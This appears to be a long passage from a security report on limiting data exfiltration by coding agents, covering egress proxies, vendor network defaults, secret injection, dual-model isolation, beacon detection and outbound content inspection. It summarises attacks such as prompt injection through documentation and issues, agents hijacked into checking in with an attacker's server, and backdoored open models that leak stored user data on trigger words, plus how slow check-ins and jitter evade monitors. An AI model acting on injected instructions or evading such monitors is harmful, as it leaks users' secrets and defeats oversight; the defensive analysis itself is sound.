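| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The installer fetches a charting library from the package server | Forward | The host and method match |
| A script sends a file to a different project on the code host | Refuse | The host matches but the path does not |
| The library's set-up script contacts an unfamiliar server | Refuse | The host is not on the list |
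| A test program asks the cloud metadata service for credentials | Refuse | The address is link-local |

The second decision depends on decryption. Without it, the proxy could check only the host, which is permitted, and would forward the file. The third request could be a theft, or it could be the library reporting usage statistics to its makers. The proxy blocks it either way, so the policy works without anyone knowing which it is, but a blocked request in the log doesn't prove there was an attack.

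### What vendors restrict by default

The makers of coding agents all offer some form of this control, but their defaults differ widely, sometimes within one company. According to Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference*, Managed Agents environments that customers create through the API have unrestricted network access by default, while those from Claude Studio have limited access. The table shows the defaults in the vendors' manuals as of late 2026.

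| Product | Default network access | What the restriction leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the user's machine (Anthropic) | Most commands need approval; an optional sandbox asks about each new host | Built-in web tools, local MCP servers and some other processes |
| Claude Code in the cloud (Anthropic) | A long list of package registries, code hosts and cloud services | GitHub traffic, MCP connectors and hosts with stored secrets, which use other routes |
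| Claude Managed Agents (Anthropic) | Unrestricted or limited, depending on how the customer creates the environment | In limited mode, attached files and GitHub repositories stay available |
| Codex on the user's machine (OpenAI) | Off; commands that need the network require approval | Web search, which uses an index that OpenAI maintains |
| Codex in the cloud (OpenAI) | Off while the agent works | Set-up scripts, which have full internet access |
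| GitHub Copilot cloud agent (GitHub) | A firewall with a list of package sources and similar hosts | MCP servers and set-up steps |

Codex has the strictest starting point. With its proxy on and no rules set, commands cannot reach any outside host. But users can easily weaken this by accident, because the network switch and the proxy are separate settings, and turning on the network without the proxy gives unrestricted access.

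Users have to turn on Claude Code's local sandbox themselves. If it cannot start, for instance because a component is missing, the program shows a warning and runs commands without it unless an administrator has changed that setting. Commands in the sandbox can read most of the computer by default, so protecting secrets depends largely on the network limit. The Anthropic manual also lists what runs outside the sandbox, including the built-in web tools and local MCP servers.

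GitHub says its firewall "should not be considered a comprehensive security solution". It covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, and GitHub acknowledges that a sophisticated attack may bypass it. In April 2026, GitHub began letting organisations set the rules for all their repositories at once (*Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026), but by default each repository still uses its own settings.

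Some agent products still allow unrestricted network access by default. Cursor's cloud agents have internet access by default and run every terminal command without approval, which Cursor warns in its manual creates a risk of exfiltration. Anthropic recommends limited access for Managed Agents, but this is not the default for environments created in code. Anthropic also writes in its manual that "Model behavior is not a security control", which is a good argument for changing the default.

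### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

Governments have endorsed limits on outgoing traffic in more general terms, mainly in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from cyber agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The US National Security Agency announced it on 30 April 2026 (NSA, 2026), and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency did so a day later (CISA, 2026).

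The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners address the subject most directly in their advice on human approval. They recommend review or approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, and give "system resets, network egress or deletion of critical records" as examples. They say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. The agencies also recommend controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, and separate domains for high-risk agents so that one failure does not spread.

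The guidance recommends an allowlist for tools and their versions, and warns that incomplete or outdated allowlists can give agents more access than intended. It does not prescribe an egress proxy or a list of permitted destinations, so an organisation could follow it without adopting default-deny, for example by having a person approve each connection.

That would be hard to sustain for a coding agent, which may make hundreds of requests while installing one project. An allowlist is a more practical way to meet the same recommendation, because a person approves the routine destinations once, in advance, and then reviews only the exceptions.

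### What the restriction costs

The most common complaint about restricting destinations is that it stops ordinary work. Software projects depend on packages from many places, and an installation can fail because one server is missing from the list of allowed destinations. In *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users could not install their projects' packages until one of them suggested moving the command to the set-up script. Another user still got errors from one package afterwards.

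Allowing the right host does not always help. In *Codex internet access not working*, a user's tests could not reach an outside service, and a reply explained that programs of that kind had to be configured to use the proxy. Some tools do not work well with the restrictions. Docker is incompatible with Claude Code's local sandbox, and the package installer Bun has trouble with the proxy in Claude Code's cloud version. The forum threads are anecdotes that don't show how often this happens, but OpenAI's own manual says that finding the right domains may take "some trial and error".

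These failures can weaken security too, because people look for ways around them. If a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, Claude may retry it outside with the user's permission, unless an administrator has disabled that option. When a command requests a new host, the user also gets a prompt and can add the host to the list permanently. NVIDIA's team objects to such lasting approvals because one legitimate approval can help a later attack. It wants a new decision each time an action would break the isolation rules.

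Asking the user to approve connections weakens the original guarantee. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the colleague had already agreed to run the prompt and might well have approved the connection too. A rule that refuses unknown hosts without asking avoids this problem, and Claude Code lets administrators choose it. The rule also suits agents that work overnight, when nobody is there to answer.

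Despite these drawbacks, a firm boundary saves people some work. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, because commands inside the boundary no longer needed approval. INNOQ's developer did not feel able to let agents run long tasks without approving each step until after setting up the proxy.

Research is harder to restrict than installation. An agent comparing products or looking for the cause of an obscure error cannot know in advance which sites will have the answer. Managed Agents also applies its host list to web searches and drops results from unlisted sites, so a strict list would defeat the purpose of the search. Anthropic advises using unrestricted access only for such tasks, and keeping secrets and sensitive files out of the sandbox when doing so. This is sensible, but it means that open-ended research has to be protected by something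 other than a host list.

There are partial solutions. By default, Codex searches an index that OpenAI maintains and does not fetch live pages, so the agent can read a result without contacting the site. The agent may miss recent changes, and the stored page can still contain an injection. INNOQ's developer keeps the coding agents, which have access to the project, off the web and gives them almost no network access. For research, the developer uses a chatbot in the browser, which can visit any site but has very little private data.

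### Mirrors, short lists and offline work

A company can avoid much of the trouble with installations by keeping its own copies of the packages it uses. The agent then needs access to one package server, called a private mirror, instead of many public ones. GitHub gives an internal package registry as its example of an allowlist entry that an organisation might add for all its repositories.

A mirror takes effort to maintain, and an agent that needs a new package may have to wait for someone to add it. A hostile package is just as dangerous on an internal server, so a mirror protects only as well as the company checks what goes in. If the mirror has a private address, the block on internal destinations also applies to it. In Codex, adding the mirror's name to the allowlist is not enough, so the administrator has to make an exception for its exact address.

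A simpler improvement is to tailor the list of allowed hosts to the task. An agent that edits a website does not need package sources for six programming languages or access to several cloud providers. Claude Code's default cloud list has more than 100 entries and Codex's optional list of common dependencies has about 70, because both have to suit almost anyone. INNOQ's developer needed only 12 and rarely had to change them. This is one person's experience, and a large company would need more, but it suggests that a single project can manage with far fewer hosts than the presets include.

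Operators usually build an allowlist by starting with very few hosts, checking which requests the proxy blocks, and adding the hosts the work requires. They should find out why the agent tried to reach each host before adding it, because a repeatedly blocked address may belong to a forgotten dependency or to an attacker whose code keeps retrying.

A third approach separates installation from the agent's work. In Codex's cloud version, a set-up script installs packages with full internet access before the agent starts, and the agent then works offline by default. OpenAI also removes any secrets that the user configured for the environment before the agent starts. If the agent then reads an injected instruction, it has neither those secrets nor a connection. If the agent needs another package halfway through, someone has to change the set-up and start again, or allow limited access.

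Claude Code's cloud version also has a set-up script, and it saves the resulting files for about a week so that later sessions can reuse them. However, the script has the same network setting as the agent, so the installation fails when network access is off. Changing the permitted hosts makes the script run again, so a user cannot install everything with the network on and then switch it off while keeping the saved copy.

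The two phases protect less against hostile packages than against injections. A package that runs code during installation runs it in Codex's set-up phase, which has full internet access and the configured secrets. GitHub's firewall does not cover set-up steps either. The offline phase protects only what happens after installation, so a company that relies on it should also limit the set-up script to packages the company has checked, ideally from its own mirror, and give the script only the secrets it needs.

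## The case for keeping secrets out of the agent's reach

OpenAI removes configured secrets before Codex starts work, which protects them even if a network rule fails. Anthropic states the principle as "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated". A password that is absent from the environment cannot leak through a permitted host, a name lookup or a misconfigured proxy, no matter who or what caused the attempt.

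A network control has to cover every route out of the environment, and people overlook routes. Removing a key from the environment keeps the agent from leaking it, without anyone having to identify those routes. NVIDIA's AI Red Team warns that "exposed secrets remain a risk" even with network limits.

Most environments put secrets within the agent's reach by default. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) notes that the programs an agent starts often receive cloud and model keys only because nobody removed them from the environment variables. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for agents in healthcare, describes an audit that found keys in shell start-up files, in project folders and in configuration files that any account could read. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, use the term "authorization by exposure" for the usual arrangement, in which the operator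 lets an agent use an account by giving it a reusable key.

### How secret injection works

Secret injection lets an agent use an account without holding the key. Docker's *Manage credentials* documents a working version in Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in isolated environments. Suppose the agent that maintains an online shop needs a package from a private server, `packages.example.com`:

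1. The developer stores the server's key outside the sandbox, normally in the operating system's keychain, and names the domain that may receive it.
2. Inside the sandbox, the environment variable that would usually hold the key contains a placeholder, a made-up string that unlocks nothing.
3. The package installer sends its request with the placeholder where the key should be.
4. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, checks the domain, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.
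5. The server answers the proxy, which passes the reply back into the sandbox.

An attacker who gets the agent to reveal its environment variables obtains only the placeholder, which is useless on any other server because the proxy replaces it with the real key only in requests to the named domain.

The agent can still receive the key if the server repeats it in its reply, for instance in an error message that quotes the request. Docker's proxy searches replies for keys that a user has added under this placeholder scheme and masks any copy it finds. Docker acknowledges that the search cannot recognise every altered form of a key.

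The proxy has to decrypt the request to replace the placeholder, which requires the certificate work that put INNOQ's developer off. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes a way to avoid that work. The operator gives the agent a custom tool that passes requests to a service outside the sandbox, which logs in and makes the call. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Agentic Workflows, which run agents inside GitHub's build automation. One separate container holds the key for the language model, and another holds the keys for outside tools.

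Vendors don't always mean the same thing by "injection". In NVIDIA's OpenShell, a router outside the sandbox removes any key the sandbox sends with a model call and adds the real one. But OpenShell's gateway also injects credentials into the sandbox when it creates the sandbox, and NVIDIA's promise that the agent never holds the key applies only to model traffic. Buyers should therefore check whether each key ends up inside or outside the sandbox.

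SSH keys need another method because they never travel in a request. A program uses the key to sign a challenge from the remote machine. Docker forwards these signing requests to a helper outside the sandbox, so the agent's programs can use the key but not read or copy it. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) object that a general signing channel still gives the agent a great deal of power. In their design, a broker outside the agent's control makes the SSH connection and runs only commands that fit an approved template. They accept that this breaks workflows built around forwarding.

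### What a hijacked agent can still do

The same objection applies to secret injection in general. Yu and colleagues distinguish extraction, in which the attacker obtains the key, from misuse, in which the attacker gets an unauthorised operation done with it. A proxy that adds the key to every request for an approved service prevents extraction but not misuse. *Caging the Agents* states that whoever takes over the agent can use the proxy. They could then download private packages, delete records or run up charges, as far as the account allows.

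When a proxy holds the key, an attacker who compromises the agent can still use the key, but only through that agent. The proxy can log and limit each request, and the attacker loses access when the environment shuts down. This is much better for the owner than a stolen key, which works from anywhere until it expires or the owner revokes it.

Jin and colleagues also try to limit misuse. Their broker checks the method, host and path of each web request, then compares the body with a fixed format before adding the key. In their tests, prompts that asked the agent to reveal a web service's key succeeded in every run on two systems that gave the agent the key directly, and in no run with the broker. The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request.

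The tests are much less informative about misuse. None of the three systems made an unauthorised request in any run, so the experiment cannot show whether the broker's extra checks made a difference.

Yu and colleagues go further by tying each use of a secret to the user's consent. The agent proposes an exact operation, the user approves it with a cryptographic signature, and a separate custodian that holds the key carries out the operation within the limits the user signed. They prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a compromised agent cannot use approval for one operation to carry out another. The proof doesn't cover whether the user understood what they approved. The scheme seems well suited to payments or software releases, but a project that makes hundreds of authenticated requests would need a broader form of approval.

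GitHub uses fixed limits instead of a prompt. While an agent in Agentic Workflows runs, it can only queue proposed changes to GitHub, and ordinary software checks the queue after the agent finishes. The workflow's author chooses which kinds of change to allow and how many, such as three pull requests per run. The software also removes secrets and can strip out web addresses. GitHub added these checks because an agent without any secrets could still flood a project with pointless reports or post objectionable links.

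### Tokens that open less and expire sooner

If a tool works only with the key inside the environment, the operator can still limit what the key opens and for how long. A scoped token might allow reading only one repository, and a short-lived token expires after minutes or hours. NVIDIA's team recommends starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the task needs, ideally from a broker that issues short-lived tokens on demand. Claude Cowork keeps the user's own credentials in the keychain outside its virtual machine and gives each session a narrower token, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own login.

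A script can easily copy a database in an hour, so a short token lifetime mostly protects against later discovery, such as someone finding the token in an old log. A narrow scope helps immediately, but how much it helps depends on whether the operator foresaw what someone could do with the remaining access.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company did not rely on limiting the scope of tokens. An early design of the service ran Claude's code in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment. An attacker could then have used the tokens to start new sessions without restrictions. Anthropic considered narrower tokens, but judged that they encode an assumption about what Claude cannot do with limited access, and that such assumptions go out of date as models improve. It put the tokens out of the sandbox's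 reach instead. This reasoning is sound where an operator can do the same, but if a tool has to hold the key, a narrow token is still far better than a broad one.

Willison's advice to use non-production accounts with strict spending limits applies the same reasoning to money and data. Someone who steals such an account's key can disrupt test systems and spend up to the limit, but can't reach the systems that serve customers. If the test database contains copies of real customer records, however, the thief can take those too, and the account limits little besides spending.

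### Fewer files and fewer leftovers

Keys are often stored in files, so a proxy achieves little if the agent can open those files. The Antigravity case showed that restricting a single tool is not enough, so the operating system or the container has to enforce the restriction. NVIDIA's team suggests three levels: a company-wide list of blocked files that no user can unlock, a short list of files outside the project that the sandbox may read, preferably only during startup, and a block on everything else outside the project unless the user approves.

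The project folder can also contain credentials. Anthropic warns that even read-only access can expose them, and it lists files to exclude or clean, including environment settings, cloud logins, package-server tokens and private keys. Copying only the necessary source files into the sandbox is safer than working through such a list, because nobody has to remember everywhere a key might be.

GitHub chose a less strict approach for Agentic Workflows. Coding agents need compilers and other programs that the build machine already has, and reinstalling them in the agent's container would have duplicated work and required allowing more network destinations. So the agent has read-only access to the machine's files, with empty folders covering selected locations. This keeps the developer's tools available, but the agent can also read any secret in a location that nobody thought to cover.

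Long-lived sandboxes also collect new secrets, including cached logins, downloaded files and code from earlier projects. An agent compromised on Friday could leak what a different task left there on Monday. NVIDIA's team advises destroying the environment after each task or rebuilding it on a schedule, such as weekly for a virtual machine. Claude's chat service destroys its environment after each session.

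### Separating the reader from the actor

Capability isolation is for tasks that need both untrusted text and powerful tools. It splits the agent so that the component reading the text cannot act on it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) requires that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

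In the "dual LLM" pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and calls the tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The protection depends on what passes between the two models.

The first is a value in a fixed format. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. A separate quarantined model reads each file and may answer only yes or no when asked whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can still be wrongly included in the email, but it cannot pass on an instruction to collect other files, because a single yes or no cannot contain one.

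The second option is to give the privileged model a reference. The quarantined model might extract an email address from a web page and store it under a label. The privileged model then plans with the label, for example by asking to send a message to that address, and never sees the text the label stands for. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, fills in the real address when it makes the call. The attacker may be able to change the address but cannot add a step to the plan.

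*Trident* (2026) adds a third model, which sets the policy for what the agent may do. This model receives neither the planner's requests nor the results of tool calls, because an attacker could use either to influence the policy. The planner can still send the quarantined model questions about outside text, but the format of each answer must be fixed beforehand.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent's quarantined model turn outside documentation into a strict description of the library's functions, with each name limited to, say, 30 characters. If the charting library's documentation in the invented test were converted this way, a planted paragraph about the project's settings would be very unlikely to survive. The conversion would also remove the explanations and examples, which are often the reason for reading a manual.

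A fixed plan also works poorly when the task depends on what the agent finds along the way. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that a plan made before reading anything untrusted cannot use information that turns up later, unless the system allows replanning or some restricted feedback. Debugging a program would run into this limit immediately, because each error message determines the next step. More feedback makes the agent more useful, but it also gives an injection more opportunity to influence what the agent does.

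Anthropic also warns that a main agent may trust a sub-agent's summary more than a raw web page because the summary comes from inside the system. If the summary is free text, it can carry an injected instruction from the page, and the main agent may trust that instruction more than if it had read it on the page. The split therefore protects only if the orchestrator enforces the summary's format or the main agent treats the summary as untrusted.

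### The same compromise in two environments

Suppose the developer's agent follows the hostile manual and runs a script that collects everything it can find. In one case, the agent works in the developer's ordinary shell. In the other, it works in a new container with a generic account, placeholders for keys, and the current project's files except the settings file. Neither case restricts where the script can send data, so any difference in what leaks comes from what the environment contains.

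| Data | Ordinary shell | Stripped environment |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The laptop's name, internal addresses and public address | A generated name and container addresses; the public address is still visible |
| User | Account name, real name and work email | A generic account; contributors' names if the copy includes the project's history |
| Platform | The laptop's operating system and installed tools | The container's operating system and tools |
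| Credentials | Cloud keys, repository and package tokens, unprotected SSH keys | Placeholders, plus any password that somebody wrote into the code |
| Source code | Every project on the laptop | This project, in full |
| Context and memory | The current conversation and notes from earlier work | The current conversation |

The credentials row improves most. In the ordinary shell, the script gives the attacker a way into other systems, while in the container the attacker can only send requests through the proxy until the task ends. The attacker still learns that the code ran, and the current project's source code leaks as completely from the container as from the laptop.

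### Code and mail that the agent has to read

Source code and mail differ from keys in that no proxy can add them afterwards, because their contents are what the agent works on.

In July 2026, four months after GitHub described its zero-secret design, Noma Security disclosed that an outsider could use GitHub's own agent to extract data from an organisation's private repositories. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the attacker only had to post a single issue, a public request or bug report, in one of the organisation's public repositories. Noma's Sasi Levi explains in *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* that the attack needed no stolen credentials, because the agent already had read access to repositories that the attacker could not open. Holding the keys in another container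 therefore did not prevent the leak. If the agent had been able to read only the public repository, it would have had nothing private to leak, but it could not have done work that spans several repositories.

Splitting the agent doesn't fully solve the problem either. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to answer an email, using the user's recent messages to find the information the sender wants. The quarantined model that drafts the reply has to see both the email and the private messages. It cannot call a tool, but a hostile email can still influence what it writes, and the privileged model will send the draft without reading it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches the same result in a formal model. The injection adds no tool call, but it causes the quarantined model to copy private notes into a reply that the agent was already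 going to send.

That analysis also examines a stricter version, in which software tags each piece of data and a monitor checks the tags before anything goes out. The tags stop some leaks but don't protect every plan, because they track the data and not the choices based on it. Whether the agent sent a message can reveal something private, even if the message contains nothing secret. A monitor strict enough to keep all private mail from outsiders would also block the honest version of the user's request.

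The usual argument is that a sandbox needs limits on both secrets and destinations, and for source code this is convincing. Suppose the sandbox contains one project and no keys, and an egress proxy blocks unknown servers. If the code still leaks through a permitted service, the attacker gets one project and no logins to the company's other systems. If a hostile package gets into a sandbox full of keys, a single gap in the allowlist can expose all of them. Anthropic recommends both limits for this reason, and warns that an agent can send data to any domain on the allowlist.

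Mail needs finer destination control because every message goes out through the same mail server. If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to a named manager, the system can fix the recipient before the agent reads anything. A hostile calendar entry could then alter the text of the message but not send it to a stranger. Fixing the recipient doesn't help when the user asks for a reply to an attacker's email, because the attacker is the correct recipient. The system can still limit the drafting model to that email thread, so that the model can't put anything from the rest of the mailbox in the reply. If the reply needs information from other messages, the user needs to read the draft before it is sent, though Beurer-Kellner and colleagues caution that even a vigilant person may miss data hidden in the text.

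## The case for monitoring: beaconing and the contents of outgoing traffic

If a hostile email gets the agent to include private text in its reply, neither earlier control will stop the leak. Only the text of the reply is unusual, so a control that doesn't inspect outgoing text will miss it.

Monitoring is needed because an allowlist can still let data out. Unless its model runs locally, an agent has to reach the company that serves the model, and a coding agent usually needs a code host and a package server too. Each of those connections can carry stolen data. People also make mistakes with allowlists, or add a host in a hurry because an installation failed. When a key leaks, its owner can revoke it only after learning of the theft. A good record of outgoing traffic also shows what left and when, so the owner can work out which keys to replace and whose data the attacker now has. Tenet claimed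 that existing security tools missed its agentjacking callbacks, and if that is right, it is as much a reason to improve monitoring as to distrust it.

A proxy can hold a single request while it inspects the contents, then refuse to forward it. Detecting a suspicious pattern takes several requests, so the first has already left by the time monitoring can act.

### What an attacker gains from beaconing

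Beaconing means repeated callbacks from the same environment, often at near-regular intervals. *Network Security Modeling using NetFlow Data*, a 2021 study of hijacked computers, describes beacons as short, routine messages signaling that an infected machine is available and listening for instructions.

 

Each callback confirms to the attacker that the foothold, meaning the code or standing instruction left in the environment, still works. Attackers need this confirmation because owners rebuild machines and revoke keys. The server's reply can also carry the next instruction. Many firewalls block connections from outside but allow those that start inside, so an attacker who wants to direct a machine generally waits for it to connect. Security engineers call a server that sends instructions this way a command-and-control server.

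Repetition also helps the defender, because a beacon must keep sending requests to be useful, while a theft in a single request may be over before anyone looks. Elastic, which makes search and security software, argues that finding a beacon in the first hours or days can let defenders remove an intruder before the attack succeeds.

### Scoring regularity

The simplest test looks at the gaps between connections from one machine to one destination. A program that calls every minute has an interval of 60 seconds. Many attackers add jitter, a deliberate variation in the timing, so that the gaps are no longer equal. Detectors therefore measure how much the gaps vary relative to their average:

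score = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

Statisticians call this the coefficient of variation. Perfectly even gaps score 0, events that arrive at random at a steady average rate score about 1, and bursts separated by long pauses score higher.

Traffic from Havoc, a framework for controlling compromised computers remotely, is an example of regular beaconing. *Plug. Play. Persist. Inside a Ready-to-Go Havoc C2 Infrastructure* (Di Santo, 2025) analyses a server that an attacker had prepared for Havoc and describes a "heartbeat of one-minute GET requests" known from earlier intrusions. If every gap between requests were exactly 60 seconds, the score would be 0. If network delays produced gaps of 59, 61, 60, 60, 62 and 58 seconds, the mean would still be 60, the standard deviation would be about 1.3, and the score would be about 0.02.

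The irregular case comes from a coding agent. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) prints the log of a test server that received six callbacks in 20 seconds, each with the machine's name and a harmless marker. They arrived at 19:21:47, three times at 19:21:56, and then at 19:22:03 and 19:22:07. The gaps between them are 9, 0, 0, 7 and 4 seconds, with a mean of 4 seconds and a population standard deviation of about 3.6.

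| | One-minute heartbeat, with invented delays | Dabirsiaghi's log |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in seconds | 59, 61, 60, 60, 62, 58 | 9, 0, 0, 7, 4 |
| Mean gap | 60 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Score | 0.02 | 0.91 |

Givre's *Hunting for C2 Beaconing with Python* treats a score below 0.1 over at least 30 connections as a strong sign of a beacon. The one-minute heartbeat would meet that standard within half an hour. Raising the score limit to about 0.3 catches some beacons with jitter but also flags more harmless programs.

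The six callbacks fail the test at either limit, and Givre would not score them, since he requires at least 20 connections. A longer log would probably not help much, because the timing followed the agent's work rather than a clock. A set-up program sent the first callback, and the others came whenever the software it had installed ran. The last five callbacks carried identical data, which is more useful to a defender than their timing.

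Elastic's own method divides a six-hour window into short periods and counts the connections that each program on each machine makes in every period. For a fast beacon, the counts hardly change from one period to the next. To find a slow one, the method measures autocorrelation, which is how well the series of counts matches a copy of itself shifted in time. This can find any repeating pattern, including two calls close together followed by a long pause, and Elastic adjusts it to allow for moderate jitter. The method also checks whether the messages are all about the same size.

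The size check proved useful in Elastic's tests on real malware. Koadic, a remote-control tool, called in regularly with messages of nearly constant size and met every criterion. Emotet called in rarely and with a lot of jitter, but the check detected it because its outgoing messages varied little in size.

The limits that separate regular from irregular traffic depend heavily on the data. *Whetstones* (2026) applied the same ratio to events on a computer, such as program activity, instead of network connections. With a limit of 1.5, it caught all 15 processes of an adaptive malware agent and wrongly flagged one of 15 ordinary processes. That limit is five times Givre's looser one. Dabirsiaghi's callbacks would fall below it, but so would any network traffic that arrives at random. The reported false-alarm rate of 6.7% is also very uncertain because it is based on only 15 ordinary processes.

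### Ordinary software that keeps calling home

Much legitimate software behaves like a beacon. Givre lists update checks, usage reports (telemetry), clock synchronisation, checks for revoked security certificates, and the small messages that online services send to keep a connection open. Elastic calls beaconing "neither good nor evil by definition" and offers its method as a way to narrow a search; an analyst then decides whether the traffic is malicious. Elastic tested the method for three weeks on an internal network of about 2,000 machines and had to exclude programs it knew were harmless. The alert rule it ships, *Statistical Model Detected C2 Beaconing Activity*, has a severity of "low".

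Agents add regular traffic. They may report usage to their makers, check a mailbox on a schedule or run a task every night. They also contact the model's provider at every step of their work, but a monitor can exclude this traffic because its timing depends on the work and it goes to a known address.

Excluding whole programs works less well for agents than for an update checker, which has one job and traffic that rarely changes. An agent's legitimate requests and the ones an attacker has prompted come from the same program, so an exclusion for the agent would hide both. Excluding a program only for particular destinations is safer. Givre also suggests giving more weight to a destination that no other machine in the organisation contacts.

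### Agents that take instructions from outside

Johann Rehberger, who tested Devin, has demonstrated remote control of agents in two quite different forms. Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs* describes the first and dates from October 2024, a few days after Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Claude objected to some of Rehberger's early attempts, but a hostile web page later led it to download and start a remote-control program, which connected to his server. From then on it was a conventional intrusion, with a separate process and a connection that ordinary security tools can look for.

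The second demonstration, in March 2026, needed no such program. In Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander*, Rehberger describes getting three agents, OpenClaw, NanoClaw and Kimi Claw, to check in with his server for tasks written in plain language, which they carried out with their own tools. In one test, OpenClaw opened a mailbox, took a screenshot and uploaded it to the server.

The check-ins relied on features the agents already had for recurring work. OpenClaw runs a routine check every 30 minutes by default, and NanoClaw can run scheduled tasks. The resulting traffic would be hard to interpret with a regularity test, because a hijacked agent connects at the same intervals as a healthy one. The test would also be slow, because at one connection every half hour it would take nine and a half hours to reach Givre's minimum of 20. A sandbox that its owner destroys after each task may not last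 that long. Rehberger expects future compromised agents to check in even less often.

The hijacked agents did not follow the planted instructions reliably. One noticed them while summarising its daily notes, another stopped following them after a while, and some carried out only part of them. Rehberger does not report success rates, so the demonstrations show that this kind of control is possible but give little indication of how often it would work.

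His advice to defenders relies mostly on signs other than timing. A standing instruction has to be stored somewhere, so he recommends watching an agent's configuration files and skills for unexpected changes. He also recommends logging prompts, because it is otherwise very hard to reconstruct why an agent did something. Finally, he recommends having a switch that disables agents at once and making credentials easy to replace, ideally automatically.

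### Inspecting what a request contains

Content inspection searches outgoing data for material that should stay inside the environment. It works only on readable data, so encrypted web traffic has to be decrypted by a proxy, as described earlier, or checked inside the agent software before encryption.

The simplest form of content inspection searches outgoing traffic for patterns and for keywords such as "password" or the name of an unannounced product. Patterns work well for credentials with a fixed format, and many online services start all their own keys with the same few characters, partly so that scanners can recognise them. A company can also search for exact copies of secrets it already knows, which is how a test server recognises a canary.

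Each of these searches can fail. A search for standard formats misses a password that somebody made up, and a keyword search flags harmless text such as a manual page about resetting passwords. Encryption or another change of form can hide a secret from a search for its exact text.

Entropy offers a way to find secrets without knowing their format. It measures how unpredictable the characters in a string are, in bits per character:

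H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i, and the sum runs over the distinct characters. In the dummy string "passpass", two of the eight characters are p, two are a and four are s, so the shares are ¼, ¼ and ½. The letters p and a each contribute ¼ × 2 = 0.5 bits, and s contributes ½ × 1 = 0.5, for a total of 1.5 bits per character.

A string of eight identical letters scores 0. The made-up string "k7Qx2mZ9" scores 3, the highest possible for eight characters, because its characters are all different and each has a share of ⅛. The word "keyboard" also scores 3 because its eight letters are all different. The formula measures only how often each character occurs, not whether the characters form a word.

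Entropy is therefore more useful for long strings. In 40 characters of English, some letters recur often, while a random key that mixes capitals, small letters and digits repeats characters much less. The filter also has to account for the type of string. A key written only in the digits 0–9 and the letters a–f cannot score above 4 bits, however long and random it is, because it uses only 16 different characters. Ordinary English prose can approach or exceed that score.

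Coding agents produce many harmless strings with high entropy. Version-control tools label each change with a long code that looks random, and package installers use similar codes to check that a download is intact. Compressed images and login tokens for legitimate services also look random. An entropy limit strict enough to catch shorter secrets would interrupt much of this work.

Neither method is much use for source code or private letters, which contain ordinary words and may include no credential. For these, the check must also consider the destination. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions and, before the agent uploads code, checks whether the receiving project is public, private or trusted. A search of the code alone could not distinguish a routine upload to a team's private project from a leak of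 the same code to a public one.

### Back-Reveal and requests that nobody inspected

Some products that filter an agent's text examine only what comes in. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes an attack, Back-Reveal, that these products can miss because it doesn't depend on a hostile document. The attacker publishes an open model trained to behave normally until a question contains certain ordinary words on a particular topic. The agent then looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker's server in what appears to be a search request.

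Zhang and Pei trained three models this way, each with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and ran them in a sandbox with invented users. The models made the hidden request in more than 94% of the tests that included trigger words, and their scores on a general test of ability fell by less than 1%. An owner who tried such a model on everyday questions would be unlikely to notice anything wrong.

The experiment also included two filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, and software that ranks search results by relevance. All of them examined the text returned by the attacker's server. When that text openly asked for personal details, the filters did fairly well, with one letting through 40% of it and the other 27%. When the text was a relevant answer to the user's question, about 99% got through, which is correct for a filter on incoming text. By then the private data had already left in the request,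 which neither filter inspected.

Nobody inspected the contents of the outgoing requests, so this does not show that content inspection fails. Zhang and Pei recommend inspecting them and flagging long, unreadable strings and anything taken from the agent's memory. They also recommend limiting both the volume of data and the entropy of the text in web addresses, using an allowlist, and forbidding any single task from both reading private memory and contacting an arbitrary server. They did not test any of these measures.

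The attack is still a strong argument for placing a monitor outside the model. When the hostile behaviour is part of the model, there may be no suspicious document to find, and the model's own judgement has failed. The outgoing request contains a sign of the leak, while Zhang and Pei note that the answer the user sees contains almost none.

### Refused connections and the programs behind them

A default-deny proxy produces useful evidence whenever it blocks something. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, logs each refusal. In an example from NVIDIA, the log entry shows that `curl`, a program for fetching web addresses, tried to reach `github.com` and that no rule allowed it. The entry also gives the process number, so an investigator can look up which copy of `curl` made the attempt.

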